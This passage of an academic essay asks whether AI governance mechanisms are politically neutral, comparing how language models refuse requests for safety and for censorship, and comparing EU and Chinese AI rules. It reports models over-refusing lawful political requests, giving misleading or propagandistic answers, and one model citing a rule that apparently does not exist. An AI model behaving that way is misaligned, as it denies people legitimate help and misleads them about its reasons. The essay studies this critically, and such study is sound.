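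A defender of premise 2 can accommodate such cases. Moses could have ordered higher bridges, and a later government could in principle rebuild them. The politics lay in choosing one design over another, so states that shared a mechanism would need to ask who chose its design and what alternatives they rejected.

Winner's bolder claim is that some technologies require one form of authority, or are at least strongly compatible with it. Nuclear weapons are a standard example of a requirement, since letting any soldier launch them would be too dangerous. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite Yuval Harari's argument that AI favours centralised government because it needs large datasets and a lot of computing power, and they note Andrew Trask's contrasting view. If a governance mechanism required central authority, a state that divides power could not change that by adopting different rules. If it were only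 strongly compatible with central authority, such a state could still use it, but would have to work harder to keep power divided.

Historians and sociologists have disputed the story of the bridges. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Bernward Joerges challenged that evidence in 1999. So did Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, who counted the bridges among the "urban legends" of their field. Pitt mentions the dispute only in a footnote, because he thinks the bridges would not embody a value even if the story were true.

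The philosophical point holds even if Winner's history is wrong. As Heyndels explains, the neutrality thesis is false if a value-laden artefact is even possible, and an official could certainly build a bridge for the purpose Winner described. Swoboda and Lauwaert therefore treat the bridges as a thought experiment. But a thought experiment cannot show that designs often settle political disputes, or that Moses's did. A government worried about a real mechanism needs evidence about that mechanism, and the bridges are now a weak precedent.

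Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, complain that philosophers have focused too much on single artefacts and their immediate social effects. Their complaint applies to the shared architecture, which includes the people who run the mechanisms and the arrangements between them. Heyndels notes that neutrality is much harder to defend once "technology" includes people and organisations. Pitt himself agrees that people have values, so even if his argument shows that the devices in an architecture are neutral, it gives no reason to think the whole architecture is.

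### How a technology changes what people choose

Someone could accept Pitt's claims about bridges and still deny that technology is neutral. *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (Morrow, 2013) starts from a different version of the neutrality thesis, which holds that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. A preference is vicious if a person deserves condemnation merely for having it, which excludes ordinary selfishness and impatience. On this version, even the Nazi gas chambers could be neutral, since only people with vicious preferences would have built them.

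Morrow argues that inventions change how much money, time or effort things take, and that people respond. His example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 units to her, a local show 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1. With a six-hour round trip, Broadway gives her 10 − 6 = 4, so she chooses the local show. A fast train then cuts the journey to an hour each way. Broadway now gives her 10 − 2 = 8, so she goes. Her tastes haven't changed, and nobody has forced her.

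The same process can make a whole group worse off. Emptying a large fishery is difficult with traditional methods but easy with industrial equipment. Each crew gains by catching more, and a crew that holds back alone loses income without saving the fish, so the stock collapses although nobody wanted that. Morrow thinks television can harm individuals in a similar way, because it makes an idle evening more attractive than learning a language, which is dull at first and rewarding much later.

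In reply to defenders of neutrality who might blame greedy crews and lazy viewers, Morrow argues that morality does not require people to make constant sacrifices that achieve almost nothing. He adds that even if such failings are condemnable, nearly everyone has them, so a technology that would be harmless only if people lacked them is not harmless. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) finds blame harder to rule out, since a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway seems to deserve some. It also points out that technology can bias people towards good outcomes. For example, cheaper monitoring could help the crews enforce a quota.

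The monitoring example shows why Morrow's argument matters for governance. A tool that makes surveillance cheap will tempt decent officials as well as bad ones, and may do some good when either group uses it. According to Premise 2, the tool's meaning comes from the political order, but the tool would give officials in both orders new reasons to watch people.

### Four senses of neutrality

People who argue about neutrality often mean different things by it. An essay published by OEB, an education-technology conference, distinguishes a ball at rest because nothing is pushing it from a ball held in place by opposing forces, which will roll as soon as one of them grows. Its author thinks no technology is neutral in the way the first ball is, because people always design for some uses rather than others. For AI governance, it is useful to distinguish four senses of neutrality.

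A mechanism has *no embedded purpose* if nothing in its design is there to serve a particular moral or political end. Pitt defends the view that technical artefacts have no embedded purpose in this sense, while Miller, van de Poel and Kroes deny this for at least some artefacts.

An artefact has *equal usability for rival ends* if people with opposed aims can use it about equally well. The graded test in the section on separating mechanisms from policies measures neutrality in this sense. An artefact made for a particular purpose can still be neutral in this way. For example, a fort built to defend a town may serve an invader just as well.

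A technology has *equal effects across societies* if introducing it changes each society in the same way. Only evidence from systems in use can establish this. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that every technology of scale affects the balance of possible outcomes, but a technology could still affect every society in the same way. Equal effects would be a problem for premise 2, because a mechanism that strengthened every government by the same amount would be neutral between governments while favouring all of them over their citizens.

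A mechanism is *justifiable to all* if everyone subject to it could reasonably accept the case for it, including people with no say in the negotiations. A sea dike has an embedded purpose, flood protection, that almost anyone living behind it could accept. So a mechanism can have an embedded purpose without being objectionable, and governments that share a value could share an artefact that embodies it.

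### Three hard cases

The first case is a *cryptographic signature*, a code that the holder of a secret key attaches to a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the code and that nobody has changed the file since. The second is a hypothetical *content label* that must record the user's legal name. The third is an AI *off-switch* that works only with a key held by one person or office.

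| Sense of neutrality | Signature | Label with legal name | Off-switch with one key-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No embedded purpose | Largely neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |
| Equal usability for rival ends | Neutral for most purposes | Not neutral if one end is anonymous speech | Neutral between reasons to stop a system, but not between sole and shared control |
| Equal effects across societies | Depends on whether signing is compulsory | Cheaper identification everywhere, with different consequences | Unequal if the key-holder is abroad |
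| Justifiability to all | Likely if signing is optional | Doubtful | Doubtful without restraints on the key-holder |

The signature comes closest to the knife. It shows that a file is authentic, which is useful for payments, software updates and news photographs. Both a ministry issuing a decree and a dissident leaking a document under a pseudonym can use one. But a source who may later need to deny having written something is safer without a signature. If a state blocks every file without an approved signature, the same mathematics becomes part of a licensing system. Pitt would blame the state for this, while Klenk could say that the signature affords censorship in that country and hardly at all elsewhere.

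If the label is only meant to warn viewers that a video is artificial, the Values-Principle gives a fairly clear result about the legal name. The warning works without a name, so the name must be there to identify people. But a defender could say that the name also helps victims of fraud to sue, which is a reasonable justification, though hardly a neutral one. The question of whether the label embodies accountability or control then resembles Pitt's question about the stadium. Heyndels would look for the answer in the records of why officials wanted the name and in how they have used it since.

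Morrow's argument does not depend on whether artefacts can carry values. Suppose a police station receives 100 complaints a month about anonymous AI-made videos, and an officer needs two days to trace each author. The station traces only the few who make threats or commit fraud. Once every file contains its author's legal name, tracing takes a minute, and a conscientious officer may well look up all 100. A court could forbid this, so the consequences depend on the country, but identifying speakers becomes easier in both kinds of state. A state that wants to protect anonymous speech could encrypt the name, but a label that never recorded the name would protect it better.

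The off-switch resembles the sea dike if its designers meant it to stop dangerous systems. The single key needs its own justification, because engineers could build a switch that requires two keys out of three. Speed in an emergency might be a good enough reason. If so, the Values-Principle would not show that the switch embodies a preference for concentrated power. Winner's bolder claim fits better, since a device that one key can operate is at least strongly compatible with one person's authority. A constitution might require the key-holder to consult a committee, but the switch would still work without the committee's consent.

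Van de Poel and Kroes would probably judge two identical switches differently if one designer chose a single key for speed and the other chose it to keep rivals out. Klenk would consider the designers' reasons irrelevant to an importing country, which faces the same risk from both switches. Pitt could agree that such a switch gives its key-holder too much power, and even that nobody should build it, but still insist that the switch itself contains no values.

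## Language models: the same methods used for safety and for censorship

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, refuse some requests. A model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent or to write a flyer for a protest. Developers in China and the United States use much the same methods to produce these refusals, so refusals are a good test of whether a mechanism can be separated from its policy.

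### How a developer makes a model decline a request

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which the developer chooses. The developer can leave out everything about nerve agents so that the model will be little help in making one, and can use the same method to keep it from describing a suppressed demonstration.

This choice can have political effects that the developer never intended. Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article on Chinese censorship and AI models, describes a *Nature* study that used Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on almost no Chinese state media. After further training on 6,400 state-scripted news items, the model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same political questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answer was more favorable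 to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time.

The developer then trains the model on judgements. It first shows the model sample requests with suitable replies, some of which are refusals. The model then writes several answers to a request, and a person, or another AI model that follows written principles, picks the best. The training program adjusts the model to make answers of that kind more likely. The same program can teach the model to refuse questions about nerve agents or about Tiananmen Square, if the judges consistently prefer refusals to those questions.

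Developers can also put written instructions at the start of every conversation. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic, which has used such instructions to steer its model Claude away from subjective political questions. Finally, separate software can check what the user types and what the model writes, using a list of terms or a classifier, a program that scores text for categories such as violence.

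Which requests the model declines depends on the documents, judges' preferences, instructions and filter categories that people supply for these steps. In China, the state supplies some of these. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that the country's 2023 rules on generative AI require lawful training data, as well as screening and retraining to prevent illegal content, which includes incitement to overturn the socialist system. In its account of a 2025 campaign, the regulator describes companies that improved their software for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Many liberal governments would share the aim of blocking pornographic content, but not the aim of blocking politically sensitive content.

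The steps differ in how easily a new operator can change the policy. Instructions and lists of terms are settings the operator can edit, but refusals learned in training are part of the model, and changing them takes new examples, new judgements and more computing power. As with Ford's learned detectors, two governments with different policies could share the training software but not the trained model.

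### What Chinese and other models withhold

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Models refused somewhat less often in English, but the language mattered much less than the model's country of origin.

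The models sometimes answered a question but left out information. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers contained none of the essential facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu could score. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. But two of the Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were no less accurate than the American ones.

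The gap in refusals between the Chinese models and the others was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, which counts against weaker engineering or different training data as the explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the 2023 rules, refused least, but a single early model with academic origins is weak evidence. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the difference.

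*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. It uses 216 lawful, non-violent political requests, written in sets of three that differ only in the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the refusal rates in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
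| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but not for the same petition in Chinese cities. General caution cannot explain this difference, because a cautious model would have treated both petitions alike. The American models showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests to research or express a view. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government. In 2013, King, Pan and Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

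There is weaker evidence that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity and found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for the political ones. That difference was not statistically significant, and it vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT also refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures.

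Counting refusals can also understate control. In Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, refused 4 of 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, while two Qwen models released in February 2026 refused none. But the average score of the answers rose from 4.83 to 5 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). The sample is small, and a single AI judge assigned the scores.

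Frank also compared questions on sensitive Chinese topics with parallel questions on Western ones, such as the shootings at Kent State University. Of the 38 models that gave usable results, 29, including some Chinese models, treated the two sets about equally. Amazon's Nova was among the four with the largest gaps, so a model's origin is an imperfect guide to what it will withhold.

### Whether the two kinds of refusal share internal features

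A government that imported a model for its safety training might want to know whether it could have the safety without the censorship. Separating the two would be difficult if both depended on the same features inside the model.

A model represents each request as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average the lists for each of two kinds of request and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, such as the one from ordinary requests to politically sensitive ones. Frank calculated a political direction from 24 sensitive questions and 24 matched controls, and a safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

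In four of the five models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, the cosine stayed close to 0 throughout. In GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, it reached 0.93 in the early layers, but only 0.16 with a broader set of political questions. The models therefore seem, for the most part, not to represent political sensitivity as a kind of harm.

This is less informative about refusals. Both directions come from comparing topics, not from comparing refused requests with answered ones, so they could still trigger the same refusal process. Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, provides a better clue. Its internal numbers differed between the sensitive questions and the others, but it refused none of the sensitive ones in English and only about 6% in Chinese, so a model can evidently recognise a topic without refusing to discuss it.

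### A benchmark for both Chinese and European rules

If developers can train a model to follow almost any rules, perhaps one model could follow both China's and the EU's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, built a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, from four European laws and guidelines, including the AI Act, and nine Chinese ones, including the 2023 rules on generative AI. AI systems, supervised by legal experts, generated most of the 4,435 questions. The legal problem in each question is hard to spot. It may be disguised in slang, spread across harmless-looking steps of an illegal task, or apparent only when the user turns out, halfway through a conversation, to be a child.

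Each question has a list of points that an answer must include and a list of things it must not contain. An answer that covers *c* of *m* required points and commits *v* of *n* prohibited ones scores

100 × (0.6 × *c*/*m* + 0.4 × (1 − *v*/*n*)).

Legal experts who answered a small sample of the questions averaged 72.77. Three of the 24 models scored higher: GPT 5.5 (79.34), GPT 5.4 (78.50) and Claude Opus 4.8 (72.91). The best Chinese model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, scored 59.32, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32.86, although most of the laws the test is based on are Chinese. A blank answer would score 40 under this formula because it contains nothing prohibited, and ten of the models scored lower.

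Zhang and colleagues break the scores down by type of risk and by topic, such as privacy or values, but not by jurisdiction, so the results do not establish that any model does well under both sets of rules. A model that scored 95 on the Chinese questions and 63 on an equal number of European ones would average 79, about the same as GPT 5.5.

Separate scores would help, but they could still hide the main conflict. A developer can satisfy two lists of prohibitions by having the model refuse whatever either list forbids. The two kinds of state conflict when one objects to a refusal, as a rights-protecting government might if a model refused to help with a lawful protest. Like Tao's scoring module, a compliance test will miss this conflict unless it counts wrongful refusals.

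### Neutral method or hidden purpose

Those who consider the method neutral can point to how differently developers use it. Yi and BaiChuan both come from Chinese companies, but one refuses hardly anything while the other refused most of Pan and Xu's questions. The refusals are also not explained by an inability to tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked Chinese models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, three models correctly recognised that 95% of the requests that only criticised the government did not involve organising anyone. Yet the Chinese models refused 42% of such requests. On this view, the censorship is in the examples, the judges' guidance and the filter lists, and another government could replace all of these and keep the method.

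*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes political censorship from safety by defining it as the refusal of a request that is not inherently harmful. But a stability-protecting government may sincerely believe that a call to protest is harmful, so applying this definition requires first deciding what counts as harmful, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Secrecy is a more promising way to distinguish safety rules from censorship. A developer can announce, without revealing anything useful, that its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent, and a chemist who finds the rule too broad can complain. A censor who published a full list of forbidden events would be telling people about them. This kind of censorship works best when nobody notices that information is missing, and evasive or false answers hide the gap better than refusals do. The shift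 in the Qwen models would then be more than a change of setting, because it involves training a model to mislead, which a safety policy seldom requires.

Disclosure does not cleanly separate safety from censorship. China publishes the general categories of content it forbids, and Thailand's law against insulting the king is public. Developers have reason to keep some safety measures secret, since publishing the exact terms in a filter would help people avoid them. Western models also make political refusals that their developers have not disclosed.

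The best evidence of this comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board's researchers asked ten models, eight of them American, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about authorities in ten places. They sent the requests from Australia, where the law protects such criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about the five places that punish criticism of the authorities, and 14% of requests about the five that generally do not.

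Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of those about the others, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the first group and none of the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of each, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none. In one reply declining to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Claude Sonnet 4 cited a rule that it said "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers the researchers requested against Donald Trump. As far as the Board could tell, no such rules existed, and it warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

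Undisclosed political refusals therefore also occur outside censoring states. The American developers may not have known about their models' refusals. The Board could not identify the cause, but a model might learn to refuse from its training documents or from training meant to protect users. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* attributes Gemini's high refusal rate on political figures to its safety filters.

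A narrower difference remains, which is whether a restriction would still work if the developer disclosed it. If Anthropic published Claude's refusal rates for every country, its rules about nerve agents would work as well as before. The false description of Liu Xiaobo would fail as soon as users knew about it. The Board wants developers to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and which country is involved. Developers could do this and keep almost any list of refusals, even a strict one, but not omissions that work only if users don't notice them.

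### What a neutral model could be

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief based on the paper by Fisher and colleagues, argues that true political neutrality is impossible, because what seems neutral to one person seems biased to another and a moderate view is also a political position. If so, developers cannot escape these disputes by building a model that takes no political side. According to the paper, silence also tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

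These arguments rule out neutrality between all political views, but not between two particular ones. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight techniques for getting closer to it.

| Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | It may also decline harmless questions |
| Avoidance | The model offers related facts but no direct answer | The choice of facts can hint at a view |
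| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer can still sway the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and comparable topics alike | It cannot adapt to a user's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own leanings | It may reinforce them |
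| System transparency | The developer documents the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse them |

Rival governments could share some of these approaches more easily than others. Both kinds of state could adopt refusal and avoidance, but Liu and colleagues count both as forms of political control. Reasonable pluralism comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that disagreement among reasonable people was inherent in liberal democracy. A state that prohibits content undermining national unity has already excluded some of the views that reasonable people may hold. Neutrality through diversity requires a public that can choose among systems, a choice China restricted when it began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023.

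Uniform neutrality is the easiest kind to test, because a researcher can change the country in a request and keep the rest the same. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment fail this test badly, and Claude Sonnet 4 fails the Oversight Board's version. But a model that refused to write any protest flyer for anyone would pass, so this kind of neutrality could suit a government that wanted no protests better than one that wanted to protect them.

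Before testing models, Fisher and colleagues had to decide how each kind of question should be answered. They wanted several views on contested political opinions, but direct answers, with no balancing of views, to 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o directly answered about 65% of these 48 questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on about 69%. Claude was too cautious by the researchers' standard, but a government that ranks order above individual rights might consider Claude's answers more neutral.

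System transparency avoids this disagreement because nobody has to settle what the right answer is. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings and their sources, with separate versions for different countries and languages. Two governments could use the same format for very different models. Someone would still have to choose what the label measures, and Fisher and colleagues leave open whether that should be governments, companies or users.

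## European and Chinese AI rules that use the same instruments

Governments will share a mechanism only if each has a reason to want it. Premise 3 of the argument for a shared architecture is that rights-protecting and stability-protecting states have reasons to want the same mechanisms. A quick look at the law supports this. Both the EU and China require labels on AI-generated content, keep registers of AI systems or algorithms, expect developers to test models before release, and have drawn up rules against AI that manipulates people.

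The main European text is the AI Act of 2024. The EU amended it with a law of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which aims to make the Act simpler to apply, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. China has no comparable single statute. Its regulators issue shorter measures on particular technologies, along with technical standards that explain in detail how companies can comply.

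| Instrument | Who must comply | What they record | Who can see it | Harm in view | Is the state exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, EU | AI providers and professional users, including public authorities | That the content is artificial | Viewers, and anyone with a detection tool | People mistake artificial content for real | Yes, where the law authorises the use against crime |
| Labels, China | AI providers, platforms and people who post | Names or codes of provider and platform, and a reference number | Viewers see the visible label; platforms read the hidden one | Public confusion and false information | The text contains no exemption |
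| Registers, EU | Providers of high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them | Purpose, data, logic and summaries of rights assessments | The public, except for policing, migration and borders | Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights | No, but police entries are secret and shorter |
| Registers, China | Providers whose services can shape opinion or mobilise people | Type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment | The regulator; the public sees a summary | Influence over opinion and mobilisation | Internal government systems fall outside |
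| Tests, EU | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Methods, results and reasons for accepting the risk | The Commission's AI Office | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Purely military and national-security systems fall outside |
| Tests, China | Providers of generative AI to the public | Question banks, test results and checks on training data | Regulators and outside evaluators | 31 risks, from subversion to invasion of privacy | Systems that do not serve the public fall outside |
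| Manipulation, EU | Providers and professional users, including public authorities | Nothing specific | Not applicable | Distorted behaviour that causes significant harm | Only for military and national-security purposes |
| Companion AI, China (draft of December 2025) | Providers of AI with a human-like personality | Users' emotional state and dependence | The provider, and guardians in an emergency | Dependence, self-harm, manipulation, threats to national security | The draft does not address government use |

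Complaint rights are similar across the instruments. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks product safety. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, under Article 85 as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. This right adds to existing legal remedies, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170*. In China, providers must offer a complaint channel and set a time limit for handling complaints, and the 2023 measures on generative AI also let users report breaches to the authorities. People in both places can therefore complain about a company, but only the European right clearly extends to complaints that a public authority has broken the same rules.

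### Labels

The European Commission explains that the AI Act does not cover personal, non-professional use, so someone who makes a deepfake video for fun and posts it online has no duty under the Act to label it. In China, the same person must declare that the video is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function.

Chinese platforms must also check what people upload. Under the measures in AGORA's translation, a platform that finds a hidden label in a file must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares it AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it may be. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects traces of AI, it must tell viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. In all three cases the platform adds its name or code and a reference number to the file, which records part of the file's route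 to the viewer.

The European mark only has to make the content detectable as artificial. The Chinese mark does not have to contain the user's name, but in practice it comes close to naming the user, because investigators could use its reference number to find the provider's records, and China's 2022 rules on deepfakes require providers to verify their users' identities.

The two sets of rules agree much more closely about the harm. China's 2022 rules require a visible label where content might confuse or mislead the public, and the AI Act defines a deepfake partly by whether it would falsely appear authentic. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official of the Chinese regulator calls AI-made false information a common global challenge, and few European officials would disagree. But the EU makes allowances for expression, which the Chinese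 measures do not. Satirists and artists may disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work, and a publisher need not label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text as amended, exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. Contrary to what one might expect, the Chinese measures contain no such exemption, and they forbid "any organization or individual" to remove labels maliciously. But the lack of an exemption is weak evidence that the measures restrain the state, because the police are among the bodies that enforce them, and the text provides no independent check on their enforcement.

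A company could put both marks in one file. The Chinese mark alone might not satisfy the EU, which requires marks to be robust as far as is technically feasible, because the Chinese mark is in the file's header and is easy to strip out. China encourages watermarks, which are harder to remove, but does not require them. Labels therefore support premise 3 in that both sets of rules require a mark, but the record of the file's route serves a purpose that Article 50 does not require anyone to pursue.

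### Registers

The EU's register is for AI systems that could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires a provider to register such a system before selling it, and a public authority to register its use of one. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the details to register, including the system's purpose, the data it uses and how it works. An authority must also summarise its assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights and, where required, its data protection assessment.

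In China, by contrast, companies have had to file their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration since 2022 if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators apply the same criterion to generative AI. Software that sorts job applications for one employer belongs in the European register because it can keep someone from getting a job, but it is unlikely to sway the public. A popular chatbot belongs in the Chinese register, but popularity alone does not make it high-risk in the EU. The registers overlap in places because the AI Act also classifies as high-risk systems meant to influence how people vote.

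Both governments have a reason to want a register, but they want different systems in it. They could use identical database software, but the criterion for entry is a policy, and it determines which companies have to explain themselves.

European police are not exempt from registration, but only the Commission and certain national authorities can read entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. These entries also omit the system's data and logic and both of the authority's summaries, as marked in *Annex II* by Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation. The register is therefore least informative about rights where the state has the most power over people. It still gives a supervisor outside the police a list of the systems they use, which the Chinese filing rules do not require.

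The European register is also still mostly at the planning stage. The rules for high-risk systems in these areas will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide to the amendments by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendments also shortened the register entry for a system its provider considers not high-risk. The provider must still name the exemption it relies on but no longer has to summarise its reasons.

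### Tests before release

China's test is unusually specific. The current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights such as defamation, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

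| Test | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500 on core values and discrimination | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 on subjects such as China's political system, history and gender | 300 | At most 5% refused |

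The 95% figure appears in a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions. The 5% limit comes from the February 2024 technical document on which the drafters based the standard.

Providers also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of a 4,000-item sample must pass human review, and at least 98% of a larger sample must pass a software check.

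The Chinese standard counts both violations and wrongful refusals, whereas Tao's scoring module would count only violations. Under the standard, providers should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer everything else. A model that refused every question about China's political system might still pass, since those questions need make up only 4% of the smallest permitted question bank. One that also refused all questions about Chinese history and culture would probably fail. The test therefore gives users some protection against refusals but does not ensure candid answers. A frank answer might fail the safety test for harming the national image, and a refusal might count against the model in the third test, while an officially approved answer would pass both. Together, the tests would reward the change that Frank found in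 Alibaba's Qwen models, which stopped refusing sensitive questions and gave more propagandistic answers instead. The timing is consistent with the tests having caused this change but does not prove that they did.

The pass marks are loose for a test of political content. The bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on inciting subversion, so a random sample of 1,000 might include about 25. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and everything else well would score 97.5%. The refusal test needs only 20 such questions in a bank of 500, so a sample of 300 might include about 12. A model that answered all 12 instead of refusing, but made no other mistakes, would score 96%. Providers could not safely rely on these margins, because Chinese law prohibits such content. But the scoring gives a wrong answer about subversion the same weight as one about age discrimination. The drafters' priorities are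 clearer in the required list of at least 10,000 filter keywords, which must include 200 for each risk to core values but only 100 for each kind of discrimination.

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models must assess whether a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, whether it could escape human control, and whether it could manipulate people on a large scale. Each developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, tests the model, and reports its methods, results and reasoning to the AI Office. The code sets no minimum number of test questions and no pass rate.

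Both documents are voluntary, but companies can use them to comply with binding rules. Their subjects hardly overlap. China's 31 types do not include loss of control, although a separate Chinese governance framework of September 2025 discusses it. The European code does not require developers to check whether a model harms anyone's national image. The two governments could share the software that asks a model questions and records its answers, but a model's results on one test would reveal little about its results on the other.

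### Manipulation and companions

The EU and China both worry about AI that takes advantage of vulnerable people. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. The ban on manipulation covers techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would cover a chatbot that deceives someone into giving away their savings, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that merely keeps a lonely person talking every night.

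China's testing standard lists danger to a person's physical or mental health as a risk, and requires services suitable for children to let guardians limit children's time on them. The Cyberspace Administration went much further in a December 2025 draft on AI that simulates a human personality. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind them to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. The draft prohibits emotional manipulation in the same article as content that endangers national security.

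The harms that the two governments want to prevent match most closely here, but the Chinese provider protects a dependent user by monitoring the user's state of mind, while the EU restricts some monitoring of that kind. The EU bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions, and elsewhere requires organisations that use it to inform the people exposed to it. Those rules concern inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so they would not cover software that infers distress from typed messages. A European regulator might well welcome that software if it prevented suicides. Its records would be sensitive under any government, and a duty to help users in distress does not determine whether the police may read them.

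### Rights against companies and rights against the state

Risse would regard much of this similarity as superficial. He argues that AI regulation serves human rights only if a government can enforce its rules, has technological power, and is committed to rights in a way that constrains both the market and the state. On his account, China meets the first two conditions but lacks the commitment to rights, while the EU has that commitment but builds few of the most advanced models.

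Risse's strongest example against trusting the Chinese texts is Hong Kong. It had common-law protections, independent courts and a free press, and in his view lost much of this after Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. He infers that formal protections in China last only until they conflict with party control. Hong Kong's history is a reason to doubt that a clause protecting users would hold against the security services, though it is not direct evidence about AI labels or registers.

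The registers and the list of prohibitions support Risse's reading. European public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, and the AI Act bans some predictions of individual crime and restricts real-time face recognition by the police. None of the Chinese instruments in the comparison limits the police in this way. The closest provision, a clause in the testing standard, requires suitable security measures when a service supports public security or "social governance", but that duty falls on the provider. The labelling rules support Risse less well, because only the European ones explicitly exempt law enforcement.

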